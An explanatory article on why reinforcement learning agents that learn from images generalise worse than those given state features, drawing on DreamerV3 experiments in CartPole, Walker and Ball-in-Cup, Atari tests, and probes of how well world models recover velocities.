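# Why reinforcement learning agents generalise worse from images than from state features under partial observability

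## What does an agent see when it learns from images instead of state features?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment and responds with an action. In a simulated task, the designer decides whether the observation is a short vector of physical quantities such as positions and velocities, known as state features or "featurized" observations, or a rendered camera image of the same scene, known as a pixel observation. When conditions fall outside the training range, agents that learn from images do far worse than agents that learn from state features in some tasks and about as well in others.

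CartPole is a small standard task that shows the difference between the two kinds of observation. A free hinge joins a pole to a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force to keep the pole upright. *Cart Pole*, the documentation page for Gymnasium's commonly used version, lists four state features: cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity. The agent earns one point per step. An episode (one attempt) ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the agent reaches 500 steps, so the highest possible score is 500.

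### Hidden state and hidden context

The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The model assumes the Markov property, meaning that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, and earlier states add no further information. CartPole's four features have this property as long as the physics stays the same, because the simulator computes their values one fiftieth of a second later from their current values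 and the chosen push.

A single image shows where the cart is and how far the pole leans, but not how either is moving. A pole that leans two degrees to the right may be falling or swinging back up, and the correct push can differ. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this by adding a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in an ordinary MDP this function is the identity, because the agent receives the state itself. With pixels, the observation function is the renderer, which turns the four state numbers into a picture and drops the two velocities.

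*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) measures that loss in two world models, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which learn to predict how the environment will respond to actions. With a single frame as input, both had a normalised velocity error of about 130%. Supplying the true velocity cut the error to 1–2%.

The four state features also leave out the constants of the simulation. The OCaml package *fehu*, which reimplements CartPole, lists these as gravity of 9.8, a cart mass of 1.0, a pole mass of 0.1 and a length of 0.5, which is half the length of the pole. Leaving them out does no harm while they never change, but many studies of generalisation change them on purpose. A property that stays fixed within an episode and varies between episodes is called the context, and a family of decision processes that share states and actions but differ by context is called a contextual MDP.

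A contextual MDP with a hidden context is a POMDP. Kirk and colleagues take the full state to be a pair (s, c), where s is the underlying state (the four CartPole numbers) and c is the context (say, the pole length). The environment draws c at the start of the episode, and the transition function gives zero probability to any change in c. The process is Markov over these pairs. If the observation leaves out c, the agent receives only part of the state, so the problem is a POMDP. An agent with all four state features is therefore under partial observability if the pole length varies and the observation leaves it out. Adding the context to an image still doesn't give the agent the full state, because the velocities are missing.

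How much a hidden context matters depends on whether the best action changes with it. Biedenkapp (2026) gives an extreme case in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, with two contexts and two actions, each labelled 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Without information about the context, neither action is better. Remembering one action and its reward would reveal the context, which is why memory matters so much in what follows. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) prove more generally in *Contextualize Me* that if two contexts share a reachable state in which their best actions differ, no policy that depends on the state alone can be optimal in both.

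Benjamins and colleagues also measured the effect of missing information on CartPole. They sampled 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75, trained one agent on all of them without giving it the length, and trained a separate agent for each. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and completed around 40% fewer episodes. Some of that loss may come from the difficulty of learning 64 tasks at once rather than from the missing length.

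An agent can thus lack several sorts of information:

- quantities that change within the episode, such as a velocity or the position of an object that has moved behind another;
- context that stays fixed for the episode, such as gravity or pole length;
- knowledge that training never supplied. An image may show a very long pole quite clearly to an agent that has only practised with short ones, and limited training can leave uncertainty of this kind even when nothing is out of view.

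For CartPole, the first two work out as follows.

| Quantity | Four state features | One image | Several images in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position, pole angle | present | visible | visible |
| Cart velocity, pole angular velocity | present | missing | can be estimated |
| Pole length | missing | visible | visible |
| Gravity | missing | missing | only through the motion |

Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), who study both kinds of input in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, note that state features include the velocities, which the image lacks, but omit the pole length, which the image shows.

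### Ways to make up for a missing state

The textbook answer to partial observability is the belief state, a probability for every possible state given everything the agent has done and observed. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) illustrate it with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts in one of those three with equal probability, and a move goes the wrong way one time in ten. After one move east without reaching the goal, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the agent is probably at the far east end. The update multiplies two things for each candidate state s′: the probability of the new observation o in that state, and the probability of arriving there from the old belief b. It then rescales the results to sum to one:

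b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

A correct belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail of the past would help the agent to act. But updating it requires the true transition and observation functions, and an agent that learns from images has neither.

Frame stacking is a much cruder substitute. The agent receives the last few images as a single input, and anything older is lost. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) gives four frames as the current default for Atari video games, a common test bed. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), frames are stacked because one gives position and several give approximate velocity. In CartPole the velocity estimate can be rough, because in an image 84 pixels wide that spans the 4.8 units of permitted track, a cart moving at one unit per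 second shifts by about a third of a pixel per step. Benjamins and colleagues observe that stacked frames also carry some information about the context, because they show how the environment responds.

Recurrent memory has no such fixed window. A recurrent neural network keeps a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it at each step using the latest observation and action. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) describes the aim as compressing the history into an approximation of the underlying Markov state. In principle, the hidden state can capture velocities, hidden objects and hidden context. Unlike a belief state, it is not guaranteed to retain the information the agent needs. Training determines what the network keeps, and the network may discard a quantity that had little effect on its training objective.

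### The world model inside Dreamer

Prasanna and colleagues ran their comparison with DreamerV3, an agent built around a recurrent world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced it and showed that one set of hyperparameters works across more than 150 tasks. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. The RSSM splits its summary of the situation into a deterministic memory hₜ and a stochastic latent state zₜ, and at each time step t it does the following:

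1. It updates the memory from the previous memory, latent state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). In CartPole, this is where an estimate of the pole's angular velocity can persist from one frame to the next.
2. It predicts the latent state from memory alone, before using the new observation. This prediction is the prior, p(zₜ | hₜ).
3. The encoder combines the memory with the new observation oₜ and produces a corrected distribution, q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ), from which the model samples zₜ.
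4. From hₜ and zₜ together, further networks reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

Prasanna and colleagues compare the model to a video game. The memory hₜ corresponds to the game engine's memory, zₜ to the engine's random draws, and the network that reconstructs the image to the renderer.

Training adjusts all these networks together. One part of the loss penalises poor reconstructions and poor predictions of reward and continuation. Two further parts penalise the difference between the prior and the encoder's output, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The first, with weight 1, trains the prior to match the encoder's output. The second, with weight 0.1, trains the encoder to produce output the prior can predict. Both stop having an effect once the divergence falls below a small threshold. Without that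 threshold, the model could make its latent states easy to predict by removing information from them.

The policy then learns on imagined rollouts, each starting from the latent state of some stored experience. At each step, the actor network picks an action, the memory update and the prior produce the next latent state, and the reward network scores it. In Prasanna and colleagues' settings this continues for 15 steps, and a critic network estimates the rewards after that. The rollouts use no new observations, so whatever the encoder failed to put into hₜ and zₜ is also missing from the policy's training. For example, if the encoder gets a pole's length wrong at the start, the policy can train on the wrong length for all 15 steps.

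DreamerV3 suits a comparison of image and vector inputs because little else has to change. Hafner and colleagues encode and reconstruct pixels with a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and vectors with an ordinary multi-layer network. The memory, prior, actor and critic have the same design in both cases.

### How researchers test generalisation

Zero-shot generalisation means performance in contexts that the agent did not meet in training, with no further learning. Kirk and colleagues' definition allows a policy with memory to adjust to what it observes during a test episode.

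The simplest way to prepare an agent for new contexts is domain randomisation, which trains it across many sampled contexts without telling it which one is active. According to Biedenkapp, such an agent learns behaviour that works well on average but can be suboptimal in any particular environment. An agent with a world model may do better, because it learns to predict the next observation and working out the context helps it do so.

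In their CartPole tests, Prasanna and colleagues sampled 100 training contexts, varying the pole length between 0.35 and 0.75, gravity between 4.9 and 14.7, or both. Test lengths ran from 0.1 to 1.0 and test gravities from 0.98 to 19.6. Interpolation tests used contexts inside the training range, and extrapolation tests used contexts outside it. Where both properties varied in training, mixed tests kept one inside its range and moved the other outside, for example by combining a familiar gravity with a pole longer than any in training.

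Raw scores are hard to compare across contexts, because some contexts are harder than others for any agent. Prasanna and colleagues therefore rescaled each score between two reference points:

normalised score = (agent's score − random policy's score) / (expert's score − random policy's score)

Scores are normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 1. If a random policy scores 20 and the expert 500, an agent that scores 260 gets 0.5. The expert is a Dreamer agent trained on a single context. If a test context has no expert, the nearest available one is used. All the experts learned from state features, and both kinds of agent are compared with these same experts. An image-trained agent with a normalised score of 1.0 has therefore matched an expert that had the easier input.

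The study summarises many runs in one number using the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* because researchers usually have only 3 to 10 runs per task. A few extreme tasks can dominate an ordinary mean, and a median does not change even if nearly half the tasks score zero. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend bootstrap confidence intervals, which resample the existing runs to show how far the summary might shift with new ones. The interquartile mean can hide failures to generalise, because an agent can fail completely in just under a quarter of its test runs and still receive a perfect score.

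The pixel-feature gap is the test score of an algorithm trained on state features minus the test score of the same algorithm trained on pixels. It is easy to confuse with the generalisation gap, which Kirk and colleagues define as one agent's score in its training contexts minus its score in the test contexts. The generalisation gap can mislead on its own, since a policy that acts at random in both places has a gap of zero. The two measures are connected:

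pixel-feature gap at test = pixel-feature gap in training + (generalisation gap of the pixel agent − generalisation gap of the feature agent)

Suppose the feature agent scores 0.95 in training contexts and 0.90 in test contexts, and the pixel agent scores 0.80 and 0.60. The gap between them at test is 0.30. Half of that gap already existed in training, because the pixel agent had learned the task less well. The other 0.15 comes from the pixel agent generalising worse. When both agents reach the maximum score in training, as can easily happen in CartPole, where scores are capped at 500, the whole gap at test is a difference in generalisation.

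## How much worse do image-trained agents do outside their training range?

Prasanna and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on state features and on pixels, then tested both versions under physics not seen in training. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison with a new task and a new variant of the agent. In both studies, fully trained agents score about the same with either input inside the training range. Outside it, the image-trained agent loses most of its score in CartPole when the pole length changes, while the feature-trained agent loses almost nothing. In the other tests the gap is smaller or absent, and sometimes the image-trained agent does better.

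### CartPole and Walker

Prasanna and colleagues also used Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking forward. They trained each agent for 50,000 steps in CartPole or 500,000 in Walker. For every setting, they trained 10 agents with different random seeds and tested each one for 50 episodes per context.

In Walker, the researchers varied gravity over the same ranges as in CartPole. They also varied actuator strength, which scales the torque of the robot's joint motors, from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2.0 in testing. Some tests are far outside the training range. The lowest test gravity is a fifth of the lowest training gravity, and the shortest test pole is less than a third as long as the shortest training pole. The highest test values for gravity, pole length and actuator strength are each about a third above the highest training values.

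The scores below are normalised interquartile means for the agent with hidden context, which trained by domain randomisation.

| Task and what varied | Interpolation, features | Interpolation, pixels | Extrapolation, features | Extrapolation, pixels | Gap in extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| CartPole, pole length | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.169 | 0.827 |
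| CartPole, both | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.149 | 0.840 |
| Walker, gravity | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.708 | 0.056 |
| Walker, actuator strength | 0.959 | 0.947 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.000 |
| Walker, both | 0.966 | 0.952 | 0.764 | 0.666 | 0.098 |

Pole length accounts for nearly all of the CartPole gap. When the pole length is unfamiliar, the image-trained agent's score falls to 0.169, not far above a random policy. The feature-trained agent still scores 0.996, even though pole length is visible in the images but missing from its own input. Both agents also cope almost perfectly with changes in gravity, which neither input includes. Missing information about the context therefore can't be the whole explanation. A later section considers whether the pole's unfamiliar appearance explains the gap.

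Walker is harder for both agents. When actuator strength is outside the training range, both agents' scores fall by nearly 0.4 and end up level. When gravity is outside the range, the image-trained agent scores 0.056 lower than the state-trained agent. If we use the interpolation score in place of the training score, 0.022 of that gap already existed inside the range, and the other 0.034 comes from the image-trained agent's larger drop outside it. With both properties outside the range, the gap is 0.098, of which the larger drop accounts for 0.084.

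The Walker gaps are small enough to treat with caution. In the test that varied both properties, giving the feature-trained agent the true context lowered its extrapolation score from 0.764 to 0.727 with one method and to 0.677 with another. Correct information should not make the best possible policy worse, so these drops probably come from training difficulty or chance differences between runs. Either could also produce a gap of 0.056.

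In the mixed tests, where one property was inside its training range and the other outside, the feature-trained agent scored 1.000 in CartPole, against 0.701 for the image-trained agent. In Walker, the feature-trained agent scored 0.843, against 0.772 for the image-trained agent. The image-trained agent's CartPole score probably combines near-perfect results when only gravity is unfamiliar with frequent failures when only the pole is.

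### Training on one context, or supplying the true context

Prasanna and colleagues also trained agents on the default context alone. Even the interpolation tests are mostly new to these agents, because they trained with only one value of each property. In CartPole, the image-trained agent scored 0.677 on pole lengths inside the other agents' training range and 0.059 on lengths outside it. The feature-trained agent scored 1.000 inside the range and 0.995 outside. Training on 100 pole lengths brought the image-trained agent to a perfect score inside the range, but raised its score outside by only 0.11. When gravity varied instead, the single-context agents scored 0.938 from images and 1.000 from features outside the range.

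In Walker, the single-context agents show the opposite pattern on the interpolation tests. The image-trained agent scored higher in all three settings:

- gravity: 0.940 from pixels and 0.903 from features
- actuator strength: 0.959 and 0.885
- both: 0.915 and 0.842.

Further outside the training range, the feature-trained agent led again by about 0.02 in each setting. An agent trained on images in a single context can therefore handle moderate changes in physics at least as well as one trained on features.

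Two other variants also receive the true context. The first appends it to the observation, and the second feeds it directly to the world model's memory and prediction networks and to the policy. All of these agents scored at least 0.926 inside the training range. Their extrapolation scores were as follows.

| Task and what varied | Context appended, features | Context appended, pixels | Context throughout, features | Context throughout, pixels |
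|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CartPole, pole length | 0.987 | 0.210 | 1.000 | 0.374 |
| CartPole, both | 0.970 | 0.257 | 0.997 | 0.334 |
| Walker, gravity | 0.769 | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.710 |
| Walker, actuator strength | 0.597 | 0.635 | 0.674 | 0.623 |
| Walker, both | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.677 | 0.691 |

With the exact pole length as an input, the better of the two image-trained agents still scores only 0.374, a gap of 0.626. In Walker, which agent does better depends on the method. When actuator strength varies, the image-trained agent leads by 0.038 if the context is part of the observation and trails by 0.051 if the whole model receives it.

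### Equal training does not mean equal skill

Images usually take longer to learn from, but both kinds of agent had the same number of training steps. Prasanna and colleagues also tested Walker agents after 100,000 steps, a fifth of the full training. The table gives the scores for hidden context, scaled against experts trained for the same 100,000 steps, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier scores.

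| Walker after 100,000 steps | Interpolation, features | Interpolation, pixels | Extrapolation, features | Extrapolation, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.682 | 0.697 | 0.547 | 0.489 |
| Actuator strength | 0.833 | 0.674 | 0.437 | 0.376 |
| Both | 0.722 | 0.649 | 0.401 | 0.396 |

For actuator strength, the image-trained agent scored 0.159 below the state-trained agent inside the training range and 0.061 below it outside. The image-trained agent had learned the task less well, but its score fell less when the conditions changed, so it had the smaller generalisation gap. A researcher who looked only at the extrapolation scores might wrongly blame poor generalisation for its lower score. After 500,000 steps, the difference inside the range was down to 0.012, so the close interpolation scores in the main results depend on how long the agents trained.

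CartPole scores stop increasing after 500 steps, so an agent that holds the pole almost still and one that barely keeps it up can both score 1.000. The image-trained agent may have had less margin for error from the start, and the interpolation scores would not show it.

Prasanna and colleagues measured both kinds of agent against the same feature-trained experts, so different standards can't explain the gap. But the study has no image-trained expert for, say, a pole length of 0.1. An agent trained only on images of that pole might also do badly after 50,000 steps. If so, part of the 0.827 gap would come from the difficulty of learning the task from images rather than from a failure to generalise to new pole lengths.

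### Ball-in-Cup, and Walker again

In Ball-in-Cup, a ball hangs from a cup on a string and the agent has to swing it into the cup. Röder and colleagues varied gravity over the usual ranges. They varied string length from 0.15 to 0.45 in training and from 0.03 to 0.6 in testing. They trained agents for 200,000 steps, or 500,000 in Walker, again with 10 seeds.

Their own method, DALI, adds a network that infers the hidden context from recent experience. Their main results cover two versions, one with an extra training objective. They compared DALI with plain DreamerV3 and with the two context-supplied agents that Prasanna and colleagues used. The table lists the extrapolation scores they report for both inputs. The scores for plain DreamerV3 are calculated from the percentage improvements they report over it.

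| Task and agent | Features | Pixels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, plain DreamerV3 | 0.198 | 0.139 | 0.059 |
| Ball-in-Cup, DALI with extra objective | 0.372 | 0.273 | 0.099 |
| Ball-in-Cup, true context appended | 0.227 | 0.187 | 0.040 |
| Ball-in-Cup, true context throughout | 0.278 | 0.242 | 0.036 |
| Walker, DALI | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.023 |
| Walker, DALI with extra objective | 0.777 | 0.733 | 0.044 |
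| Walker, true context appended | 0.702 | 0.777 | −0.075 |

Interpolation scores were again close. All the Ball-in-Cup agents scored between 0.92 and 0.95 with either input, and the best DALI version scored 0.949 with features and 0.944 with pixels. The Walker agents scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

Outside the training range, every Ball-in-Cup agent did worse from images than from features. Plain DreamerV3 scored about 30% lower from images, and the best DALI version about 27% lower. The feature-trained agents also did badly. The best of them dropped from 0.949 to 0.372, a loss almost six times the gap between it and the image-trained agent. In the mixed tests, the same DALI version scored 0.683 from features and 0.603 from images.

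These scores pool runs that varied gravity, string length or both, so the Ball-in-Cup gap could come mostly from one property. In CartPole, the same pooling would have hidden the difference between a near-perfect result for gravity and a near-failure for pole length. Röder and colleagues attribute the larger drop in Ball-in-Cup to greater partial observability in images combined with nonlinear dynamics, but their pooled scores are not enough to distinguish that explanation from others.

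The last row of the table shows the clearest reversal in either study. With the true context appended to its observation, the Walker agent scored 0.777 from pixels and 0.702 from features. The pixel score is the best extrapolation score from pixels in Walker, and almost as high as the best from features. Röder and colleagues suggest that the true context helps the agent extract the right visual features.

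The reversal does not appear in the earlier study. Prasanna and colleagues' three Walker extrapolation scores for the corresponding agent have a simple average of 0.698 from features and 0.697 from pixels. The set-ups may differ slightly, since the two papers list different default actuator strengths (0.5 and 1.0), which would affect the runs that varied only gravity. Together, the results do not support a consistent advantage for either input on Walker once the agent has the true context in its observation.

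Three tasks are a narrow base for a general claim, and computing demands are one obstacle to adding more. Röder and colleagues made 600 training runs, which would have taken about 24,000 hours if run one at a time on a single graphics processor. They could train 10 agents in parallel from features but only four from images, because images need more memory. They also tested Quadruped, a four-legged robot, but only from its 56 state features. Plain DreamerV3 scored 0.220 in extrapolation on this task, and another version of DALI, which supplies the inferred context throughout the model, scored 0.389, so state features do not guarantee good generalisation.

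### Agents without a world model

All the results so far come from DreamerV3 and its variants. DreamerV3's world model reconstructs each observation, and reconstructing an image is very different from reconstructing a short vector, so the gaps might be specific to this kind of agent. A model-free agent learns its policy directly from experience, without learning to predict the environment. Two studies compare image and state inputs for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm.

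*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compares image-trained agents with state-trained ones only on puzzles they had trained on, so the comparison does not measure generalisation. In these two-dimensional physics puzzles, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding red ones. Matthews and colleagues trained PPO agents on 74 hand-designed puzzles, either from images or from a list of the objects and their physical properties, and tested them on the same 74. Across five seeds, the agents with the object list did slightly better. A larger gap would not have been surprising, because the list includes velocities and the image-trained policy had no memory from which to estimate them. Matthews and colleagues also tested agents on unseen puzzles, but only with object lists.

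Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, trained PPO agents on standard Atari games, then tested them on versions altered by overwriting values in memory. Some changes affect only colours, while others affect how the game plays. For example, in one version of *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still.

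The image-trained agent received the last four frames in greyscale. Its closest counterpart received a vector of object positions, bounding boxes and object types, taken from two consecutive frames. Both trained for 200 million frames with three seeds, with some settings adjusted for the vector input. The study measures the change in score relative to the original game, after subtracting what a random policy earns in each version. A value of −100% means the agent has lost all its advantage over random play.

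Across 15 games with one alteration each, colour changes had very little effect on the object-based agents. For the vector agent, this is largely because its input contains no colours. Most gameplay changes caused large drops in performance for these agents too, although they generally adapted better than the image-trained PPO agent. Greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the drops, since human players improved on 13 of the 15 altered games.

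SCoBots, which use decision trees, did best among the object-based agents, losing less than 30% of their score on nine of the 15 games. They are a less exact comparison with the image-trained agent because both the input and the type of policy differ. The type of network also matters among agents that learn from images. IMPALA, which uses a larger network and a different training algorithm, lost more than half its score on 10 of these 15 games but still averaged above expert human scores across a wider set of altered games.

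These Atari agents trained on only one version of each game, so they are closer to Prasanna and colleagues' single-context agents than to those that trained across 100 contexts. The study also has no equivalent of an interpolation test. It shows the same mixed pattern in model-free agents, where a compact description of the objects protects against changes in appearance but helps much less when the game itself behaves differently.

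## Which physical quantities do agents fail to recover from images?

Agents mostly fail to recover velocities. World models that learn from images recover positions and angles nearly as well as models that learn from state features, but their velocity estimates are much less accurate and their predictions go wrong sooner. Agents can also fail to recover some quantities that an image does show, such as the position of a very small object.

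### Estimating velocity from frames

Because a single image shows no motion, an agent has to estimate velocities from several frames. The obvious way is to divide the change in position between consecutive frames by the time between them, but dividing by such a short time magnifies any error in the positions. In CartPole, frames are 0.02 seconds apart, so an error in the measured movement becomes 50 times larger.

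The following calculation is only an illustration, but the sizes are realistic. The CartPole code in TigerControl, a software library of control problems, draws a frame 600 pixels wide and 400 high, which makes the standard pole 125 pixels long. Shrinking the frame to 64 pixels high leaves a pole of 20 pixels. Suppose the agent misjudges the position of the tip by one pixel in one frame:

- The angle is wrong by 1/20 = 0.05 radians, or about three degrees.
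- Over one step of 0.02 seconds, the angular velocity is wrong by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 radians per second.
- Over ten steps, the error falls to 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 radians per second.

With CartPole's standard constants, one push changes the angular velocity of an upright pole by about 0.29 radians per second, so an error of 2.5 is as large as the effect of eight or nine pushes. Waiting ten steps makes the error smaller than the effect of one push, but the estimate is then an average over the last 0.2 seconds, during which the agent has pushed the cart ten times. *Why CartPole?*, a playable version of the task from Imperial College London, says that even tiny delays push the system towards failure.

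Physicists who track small particles face the same trade-off. *Entropy production and non-Gaussianity of fast processes at weak damping* (2025) analyses a particle that oscillates in a trap. The error in locating the particle is the same however short the interval between measurements, so at short intervals the error is much larger than the particle's true movement. If the error is large, the best interval is about as long as one oscillation, which is too long to measure the velocity at any one moment.

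A one-pixel error is a pessimistic assumption, because anti-aliasing draws the edges of objects in intermediate shades, so a shift of a fraction of a pixel still changes the image. *FIEVel* (2024) describes a velocity sensor, made from an optical mouse chip, that resolves movements of half a pixel from images only 30 pixels across. Rounding to the nearest half pixel typically gives an error of about 0.14 pixels. For the 20-pixel pole, that would be 0.36 radians per second over a single step.

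A filter can do better still by combining many frames. Komarov, van Breugel and Kutz (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods*, call simple differences "one of the worst choices for real data" and recommend a Kalman filter or smoother when a model of the system is available. At each step, a Kalman filter predicts the next position and velocity from its model, compares the predicted position with the measured one, and corrects both estimates in proportion to the difference. DreamerV3's world model also predicts and corrects, but it has to learn both steps from experience.

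Even without images, an agent's performance depends on how it receives information about motion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2021) removed the velocities from the state features of five simulated control tasks. The agents then failed or settled on worse policies. Adding the differences between successive positions restored near-optimal performance in most of the tasks. The simulator's positions are exact, so subtracting them did not magnify any measurement error. Agents that received the last four positions without the differences did significantly worse on most tasks, although they could have calculated the differences themselves.

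Shang and colleagues then applied the idea to images by subtracting the encodings of successive frames. After a million steps, this method averaged 809 on a pendulum task, compared with 520 for ordinary frame stacking, but on a running task it averaged 556, compared with 628 for frame stacking. An earlier study, *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects* (2019), subtracted the images themselves and found that this matched or beat frame stacking in every experiment.

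### Measuring what a world model has learned

The most direct comparison of images and state features comes from *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider. They trained three kinds of world model with each input:

- DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing its observations and predicting reward.
- TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing anything.
- LeWM uses neither. It learns to predict its own next latent state, and a separate planner then searches for good actions.

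The experiments used three simple tasks: Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher. In this version of CartPole, the pole starts hanging down and the agent has to swing it up. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 trained for up to a million steps on 64×64-pixel images. LeWM trained on 200,000 recorded steps with 224×224-pixel images. Each combination of model, input and task had four training runs, each with a different seed.

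Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let f be the true transition function, r the map from true states to the model's latent states, and f̂ the model's learned dynamics.

1. *Dynamics equivariance*: f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a. Predicting the next latent state gives the same result as taking the action in the real environment and encoding what happens.
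2. *State sufficiency*: r is injective, meaning that two different states never have the same latent state.

The second condition is also needed, because a model could meet the first perfectly by giving every state the same latent state, which would contain no information. A model that encodes only single images can't meet the second condition in CartPole, because two states that differ only in velocity produce the same image.

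Latent rollout consistency, or LRC, tests the first condition. The model encodes the start of a recorded episode and then predicts H steps ahead using the recorded actions but no new observations. LRC compares the predicted latent state ẑ with the latent state z that the model infers when it does receive the observations:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

The sums run over the test episodes and the components of the latent state, and z̄ is the average of z across episodes. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means the model does no better than predicting the average. Scores can be negative.

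To test the second condition, the researchers froze each model and trained a small network, called a probe, to read each physical quantity from the latent state. They report the probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, so 100% means the probe did no better than the control. A low error supports state sufficiency but does not prove it.

In tests on 1,000 episodes of mostly random movement per task, models trained on images estimated position about as well as models trained on state features, but their velocity estimates were consistently much worse. Position errors were between 0% and 7% in most cases, while velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22%. Predictions from images also deteriorated faster and approached the accuracy of a baseline that assumes nothing moves. In CartPole, all three image-trained models diverged from the true trajectory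 within 30 steps, which is well under a second.

Random movement is a hard test for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 because they trained largely on states that their own policies visited. Half of LeWM's training data came from the same kind of random movement, which may partly explain its higher LRC. This difference in training data does not explain why results differ between image and state inputs, because LeWM's image and state versions trained on the same recorded episodes and still differed in velocity error.

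### Evidence from robot arms and video

Tests on a simulated robot arm that moves a cube show that objects' orientations can be as hard to recover as velocities. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduced LeWM, reports the correlation between each true quantity and a probe's estimate. It was 0.999 for the cube's position but only 0.386 for the arm's joint velocities and 0.164 for the cube's rotation about the vertical axis. Each probe read the encoding of one frame at a time, so a low correlation for velocity is expected. That doesn't explain the low correlation for rotation, which a single image can show.

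*Delta-JEPA* (2026) repeated the test with its own training runs and got different results. For LeWM, the correlation for joint velocity was 0.035. For PLDM, another image-based world model, the correlation for the cube's rotation was 0.904, compared with 0.106 in *LeWorldModel*. The images must therefore contain much of the information about rotation, and whether a model keeps it seems to depend on the details of training.

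Other results show that models can recover motion from video. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) trained DreamerV3's world model on videos of a frictionless pendulum, without a policy. The pendulum's energy, which depends on both its angle and its velocity, could be read from the model's memory with a correlation of at least 0.967. But the best of six untrained models reached 0.91, so a high correlation on this test does not prove that a model estimates velocity precisely.

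Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied much larger networks that process whole video clips. Probes could read a ball's speed from the earliest layers and its direction of motion from about a third of the way through the network. These networks do not choose actions, and the study did not test their predictions of the future, but it does show that learning from pixels does not always lead to poor velocity estimates.

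### Supplying the true velocity

To find out how much of the prediction gap comes from missing velocities, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole models on images together with the true cart and pole velocities. The images were otherwise unchanged, so any improvement had to come from the velocities. The models received velocities only while encoding observations and had to predict later ones during a rollout. The table gives LRC after 10 steps and the velocity error, both as percentages.

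| Input | DreamerV3, LRC | DreamerV3, velocity error | TD-MPC2, LRC | TD-MPC2, velocity error | LeWM, LRC | LeWM, velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State features | 95.2 | 2.3 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Images | 63.8 | 9.5 | 29.6 | 11.5 | 96.7 | 10.2 |
| Images and true velocity | 37.9 | 8.1 | 80.8 | 1.9 | 99.6 | 1.3 |
| One image | – | – | 27.7 | 130.6 | 79.4 | 130.4 |
| One image and true velocity | – | – | 79.5 | 1.8 | 99.3 | 1.3 |

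In the "Images" rows, TD-MPC2 and LeWM received three frames at a time, while DreamerV3 received one and relied on its recurrent memory for information from earlier frames.

Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocity closed about three-quarters of the gap between images and state features. LeWM had a much smaller gap, and adding the velocity closed most of it. With the velocity supplied, one frame worked almost as well as three, which suggests the extra frames had mainly helped the agents estimate motion.

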